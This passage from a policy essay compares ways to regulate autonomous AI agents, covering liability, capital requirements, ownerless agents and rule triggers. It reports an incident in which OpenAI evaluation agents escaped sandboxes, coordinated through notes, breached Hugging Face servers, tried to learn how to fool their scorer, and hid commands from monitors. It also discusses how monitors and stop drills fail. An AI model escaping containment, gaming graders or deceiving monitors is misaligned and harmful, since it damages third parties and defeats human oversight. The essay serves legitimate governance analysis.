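The liability shield is the most contested part. If an AIC with $50,000 causes $400,000 of damage, its victims recover 12.5% of their losses unless they can persuade a court that $50,000 was inadequate. The published outline gives no figure for an adequate amount. Jenkins (2026), who writes for corporate lawyers, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet from liability". The plan's defenders correctly answer that limited companies have always worked this way, although directors of an ordinary company can go to prison.

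Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's two public advocates are the official who would help run it and the founder of the firm that is building it. The state also has an interest, since company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue. These interests are a reason to have someone else judge the trial's results, though they don't make the idea bad.

### Making agents hold capital

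In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson asks whether agents with no traceable owner would behave better if they had money to lose. The essay explores the idea without recommending it. The idea would work only if an agent had a lasting identity and a reason to value money, and if courts could seize its assets.

The amount matters because nobody can lose more than they have, a difficulty that economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 and is considering a shortcut that saves $2,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, five times the saving. The agent's own expected loss is only $100, which is 1% of everything it has, so a purely financial calculation favours the shortcut. The capital needed to deter it is:

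capital needed = gain from the shortcut ÷ probability of having to pay

In this case the amount is $2,000 ÷ 0.01, or $200,000. If the authorities trace only half of such accidents, the amount doubles to $400,000. Few freelance agents will have that much. Pearson suggests compulsory insurance instead, as with cars, but an agent that can drop its old identity can also escape its accident record.

A capital requirement could also undermine limits on self-funding by pushing an agent into the self-funding class, since the more money an agent controls, the longer it can pay its own bills. A bank or court should therefore hold the money where the agent can't spend it. The fund could then compensate victims even if the threat of losing it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Pearson regards compensation as much easier to verify than deterrence.

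### When there is no principal

Someone has to be responsible for fulfilling the duties. If an agent has no principal because its operator died, vanished or gave away the keys, the first person to look for is whoever launched it. The law could hold that person responsible for the agent until another principal takes over or the agent stops. This wouldn't help against someone in a country that refuses to cooperate.

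Enforcement could also target the agent's property. Maritime courts can arrest and sell a ship to pay its victims even if nobody knows who owns it. Pearson, drawing on the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, suggests treating an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag. A court could then seize the agent's money at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, but not money whose only keys are sealed inside a chip.

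Broughel, a critic of the idea, observes that a rule for ownerless agents really applies to everyone they deal with, such as cloud and payment companies. A cloud company could verify an agent's principal before renting out servers, and suspend any deployment whose principal stops responding. A payment company could freeze an unregistered agent's account.

These firms can make some agents unprofitable without blocking every route. The agent in the earlier examples earns $200 a week and spends $168. If mainstream hosts turned it away and the remaining ones charged 20% more, its costs would rise to about $202 and it would start losing money. A more profitable agent would survive, and so would one running on hardware its launcher had paid for. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that strict limits on payments could also push agents into cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse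 and nobody checks identities.

All of this depends on knowing which principal each agent acts for. Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier that, like a licence plate, means little to a passer-by but lets a registry trace the agent to its principal when there is good reason. A shop selling socks might ignore it, while a bank could ask for the principal's name and proof of authority. The system would also have to track agents that copy themselves or merge.

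Engineers could build much of this from existing parts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests extending OpenID, which lets people use one login on many websites. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* is a technical specification for permanent agent identifiers, but it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and has no status as a standard.

Private firms can also abuse the power to refuse service or be too timid with it. From 2013, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pressured banks that served businesses it considered prone to fraud, and some lawful lenders lost their accounts. The June text of the AI AGENT Act has a safeguard worth copying. A platform that shuts out an agent on security or privacy grounds must give its reasons and allow time to fix the problem, and the provider can appeal to the FTC.

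### Whether to ban self-sovereign agents

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their research spending, argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that a total ban on self-sovereign agents would probably backfire. Such agents persist and fund themselves, so they would be at the top of the ladder. Ball considers their arrival inevitable, and some well-resourced people have told him that they intend to release such agents.

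An agent that has to pay for computing needs an income. Ball expects online gig work to become so competitive that it barely covers an agent's costs, while crime sometimes pays much better. If the law bars every self-sovereign agent from honest work, crime will be their only source of income, much as banning drugs left the trade to criminals. Ball would give each agent a permanent identifier, let law-abiding agents trade, and blacklist any that commit crimes and freeze their assets. Ownerless agents would still face restrictions on buying houses or operating machinery such as bulldozers.

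The argument is strongest for agents that are already loose, and weaker for agents that nobody has launched yet, because a ban can change how many there are. Ball is very unsure about that number, and thinks that in some futures operating independently won't be profitable for agents. Most companies would obey a ban, and large hosts would enforce it. Ball also calls the cost of computing the one intrinsic limit on how far agents can copy themselves, which suggests that pressure on hosts could work.

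Supporters of a ban can also point to the ban on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of banned CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, but worldwide production still fell to almost nothing by 2010. CFCs had good substitutes, and so do self-sovereign agents, since an ordinary agent with an owner can do the same work for most purposes.

Lawful agents might become a problem too. Pearson worries that if agents can own assets, the ones that pursue money hardest will end up with most of it. An agent that behaved well for three years could have the means to do serious damage, and there would still be no way to switch it off.

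The number of criminal agents is the total number of agents multiplied by the share that commit crimes. Suppose there would be 1,000 self-sovereign agents under Ball's system, 10% of them criminal, and that a ban would raise that share to 80%. The ban would reduce the number of criminal agents only if it left fewer than 125 agents in total, which means preventing more than seven-eighths of the original 1,000. If the share rose only to 20%, preventing just over half would be enough.

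Nobody has good figures for either quantity. Researchers could estimate the effect on crime by running identical agents in a sealed test economy, offering lawful work to half of them and comparing how much fraud each group commits. The agents might recognise the test, so the results would be suggestive at best. Researchers could estimate the effect on the number of agents by counting how many appear on platforms such as Spore.fun before and after large hosts start refusing them. Delaware's trial won't settle the question, because every AIC will have an owner and officials will choose which ones to admit.

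Until there is better evidence, a ban on launching these agents seems the safer default, because a legislature can repeal it if Ball turns out to be right but can't recall agents already released. The law could let agents that are already running keep working if they accept a principal and pass a stop drill, while still penalizing the people who released them.

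## Applying the three kinds of trigger to the same agents

A ban on launching self-sovereign agents is useful only if the law can identify them, and a self-sovereign agent that runs on a small model would fall below the compute thresholds in both the EU and California. A law based on properties would also have gaps. To compare the three kinds of trigger, this section applies each one to the same five cases. The first case is real and involves the research agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The other four are hypothetical: a supervised coding assistant, a hobbyist's publishing agent, an agent that runs a shop, and an agent that funds itself.

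### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

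The warning signs began in training on May 12, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed around then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity crashed the package service on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

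Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also ran code in a cloud container belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. On July 19, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

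OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The agents could already work out the answer to any task, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. One of the investigators had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

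Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion, which it announced on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach. An alert on July 19 about unusual account activity led its security team to the agents, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21.

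OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and restricted access to it, and began building more isolated sandboxes. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. After a severe alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

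OpenAI's account doesn't describe the agents copying their own model weights or buying computing power. The whole incident took place during internal testing, and OpenAI never released the research model.

### Five agents and three triggers

The compute trigger is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The general capability trigger is a hypothetical one that covers any model that completes at least half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled person eight hours. The property criteria are the illustrative ones suggested earlier.

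OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, so it is fairly safe to estimate that the frontier models here exceed 10^25. They would probably also pass the capability test. The small open model is a hypothetical one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and is assumed to fail the capability test. The usual formula (6 × parameters × training tokens) puts its training compute at about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or one-fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold.

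The other details are hypothetical too:

- The coding assistant runs on a frontier model, and a programmer at the keyboard approves every command that changes or sends anything.
- The publishing agent runs on the small model and posts to a public blog. Its owner looks in every two days and approves nothing beforehand.
- The shop agent runs on a frontier model with a budget of $100,000, which the owner can freeze at any time. It places ten orders and sends 15 messages a day. The owner checks on it every 12 hours and approves 15 of those 25 actions in advance.
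- The self-funded agent runs on the small model, earns $80 a week and spends $60. Nobody else has the keys to its wallet, and nobody can shut down its hosts.

| Agent | Compute | General capability | Properties | Should a law on agents cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents | yes, before training (estimate) | yes, before release (estimate) | not at launch; yes once they had escaped | yes |
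| Coding assistant | yes, before training (estimate) | yes, before release (estimate) | no | no |
| Publishing agent | no | no | yes, before launch, or after a complaint if the owner ignores the law | yes, with light duties |
| Shop agent | yes, before training (estimate) | yes, before release (estimate) | yes, before launch | yes, with light duties |
| Self-funded agent | no | no | yes, before launch, or afterwards if the launcher ignores the law | yes, with a ban |

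**OpenAI's research agents** are the hardest case for a law based on properties. If OpenAI had filled in a form on July 7, it would have described agents with no money, no internet access and no way to contact outsiders. The criteria for self-funding, publishing and acting unattended would not have applied, but the description would have been wrong within a day. An agent's permissions are a good measure of its hazards only if it can't get around them, which depends on its capability.

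Once out, the agents easily met two of the criteria. They posted data publicly without approval, which is category 1 for publishing. They also acted without approval for 11 days, from July 8 to July 19, before anyone at OpenAI understood what they were doing, which is category 1 for acting unattended.

Persistence is less clear. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation soon after the alert of July 19, and by July 23 staff reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped. They found one more version running and shut it down on July 29. This resembles the forgotten copy in the stop drill, which would be category 1. But OpenAI gave several orders over those days instead of one order to stop everything, so the dates can't replace a drill. The agents' return on July 8 doesn't count as persistence, because OpenAI restarted the tests itself. Cotra thinks that within six months frontier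 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, which would make the drill much harder to pass.

Even a correct classification would have done little good. For these two properties, the ladder of duties requires a register entry, a named principal, a yearly stop drill and insurance. None of these would have contained the agents, though the insurance might have covered Hugging Face's costs.

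**The coding assistant** should stay outside a law on agents, because a person who understands the work approves each step. A compute trigger covers its model even with that approval. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the same hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Training compute is the same in both set-ups, so a compute trigger can't identify the safer one.

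**The publishing agent** is in category 1 for both publishing and acting unattended, like the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. The EU would probably classify its model as an ordinary general-purpose model. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) points out that developers of systemic-risk models must monitor them after release and report serious incidents, while developers of ordinary general-purpose models have no comparable duties.

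**The shop agent** is in category 2 for acting unattended because its 12 hours exceed the one-hour threshold and the owner approves only 60% of its irreversible actions. It has to register and disclose that it is an agent, which is a reasonable burden for one that can order stock all night. It isn't self-funding because the owner can freeze the money. The compute trigger also covers its model, but the developer's pre-release tests could not have included this shop's budget, and Project Vend showed how much an agent's losses can depend on where it works.

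**The self-funded agent** is in category 1 for persistence and also funds itself, so the ladder would prohibit it. A model this small might not be able to earn $80 a week, in which case the agent would still need authorisation because of its hosts.

The compute and general-capability triggers each miss two of the five agents and needlessly burden one. The property trigger misses one, because OpenAI's agents are identified too late, and needlessly burdens none. This count overstates the burden of a compute trigger, since existing laws put the duties on the model's developer and not on the coding assistant's user. The results also depend on which five agents we choose. For example, the property criteria would needlessly burden a sales agent that sends 50 harmless follow-up emails a day, while a compute threshold would not cover it if it ran on the small model.

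### Where compute and capability do better

Compute is the only one of the three triggers that a regulator could have applied to OpenAI's research model before its first test. A capability trigger requires somebody to run tests, and in July the tests were the dangerous activity. A compute threshold also involves far fewer companies. inno3's *Open source and AI* puts the number of suppliers above 10^25 FLOP at about a dozen worldwide, and an inspector can visit all of them but not every hobbyist.

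A capability trigger handles misuse better than the other two. If a criminal used the coding assistant to attack a hospital and approved every step, the deployment would have none of the four properties, as in the earlier example of the chatbot and the pathogen. The developer could at least learn from a capability test that it should block such requests. The test would also cover a small model that became good at hacking while staying below the compute threshold.

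These advantages disappear if the law doesn't apply to internal testing. Under Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, the EU's AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Lawyers disagree about what this means for the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that the rules may not cover future incidents. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. A small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model for internal research, though that may not be enough for the Act to apply.

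The European Commission sent requests for information in October to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar breaches. It could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts accept it, the compute threshold will be a much stronger tool than the text of Article 2(8) suggests.

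### Moving the compute threshold

Lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP would cover the small model. The compute trigger would then catch all five agents, including the two it now misses.

But the threshold would then also cover every other use of the small model, such as sorting photographs. A rule that put duties on each deployment would probably burden many harmless deployments for every one it was meant to find, as grouping agents by model family would. A rule that put the duties on the developer would burden someone who gave the model away and has no control over what people connect to it. The hobbyist could also switch to a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens. Training it takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the new threshold.

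Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not affect the two small-model agents, which the current threshold already excludes. It might also exclude the other three, but nobody outside the companies can tell, because the companies haven't published the figures.

The property criteria are also sensitive to their cut-offs. If the regulator raised the category 2 limit on time between human checks from 1 hour to 12, the shop agent would leave the class, although it would still spend the owner's money all night. However, this change would affect only agents that go more than 1 hour but no more than 12 between checks, whereas lowering the compute threshold would affect every user of a model.

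### A combined rule

Compute triggers and property triggers fail on different agents, so a legislature might use both. In the simplest version, developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to test them, and further duties would depend on the properties the tests found. OpenAI would have to test its research agents, including for the ability to escape. The developers of the other frontier models would also have to test, but the coding assistant's user would have no duties and the shop's owner would have only light ones.

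This version would still miss the publishing agent and the self-funded agent. Their model is below the threshold, so testing isn't required and nobody discovers their properties. On these five agents, the simple combination removes the needless burden but misses one more agent than the property trigger alone.

Chemical law avoids this mistake. REACH's tonnage bands decide how much testing a company must do, but CLP's hazard criteria apply however little of a substance it makes. A similar rule for agents might read:

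1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must, before letting it use tools, have outsiders try to break the test environment. It must also monitor every such run and name a person with the duty to stop it.
2. Every principal, whatever the model, must declare whether the agent can spend money, contact outsiders or start copies without approval, and who can shut it down.
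3. Duties follow from the agent's properties, whichever model it uses.
4. If an agent gains a power that nobody gave it, the run stops until the principal has classified it again.
5. These points apply to internal testing.

| Rule | Agents missed | Needless burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 2 | 1 |
| General capability alone | 2 | 1 |
| Properties alone | 1 | 0 |
| Compute decides who tests, properties decide duties | 2 | 0 |
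| The five points above | 0, if everyone complies | 0, apart from the declaration |

The zeros in the last row make the rule look better than it is, because it was written with these five agents in mind. Someone who deliberately launches a self-funded agent won't file a declaration, so hosts and payment companies would have to ask for it. The declaration also adds a few minutes of work for every harmless agent.

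The fourth point would have made the most difference in July. If OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as evidence of a new power and kept the run stopped, it would have acted 14 days before its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The internal team's observation in late May came more than six weeks before that. OpenAI might still have restarted too early, because it fixed some flaws on July 5 and 6 and believed the problem was solved, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Having an outside tester try to get out of the repaired sandbox would have been a better check than the company's own confidence.

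Monitoring is the weakest part of the rule. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Küsters is sceptical, because spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. A monitor also raised an alarm in June, but staff let the evaluation run. The first point therefore gives a named person the duty to stop the run. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to monitor less, since every alarm could delay their work.

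The monitor's records may be inaccurate. Cotra reports that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained a fake command that hid what the agent was running. OpenAI says none of the attempts of this kind it observed altered the logs its own monitors see. An inspector should still compare an agent's log with records the agent can't edit, such as a host's network traffic.

OpenAI's new monitoring requirement is a kind of combined rule, since it applies only when a sufficiently capable model also has tools. It uses capability where the draft above uses compute. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon, and some may need much less than 10^25 FLOP. The draft's first point should therefore also cover any model that matches GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard hacking test, which developers should run on machines with no network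 connection.
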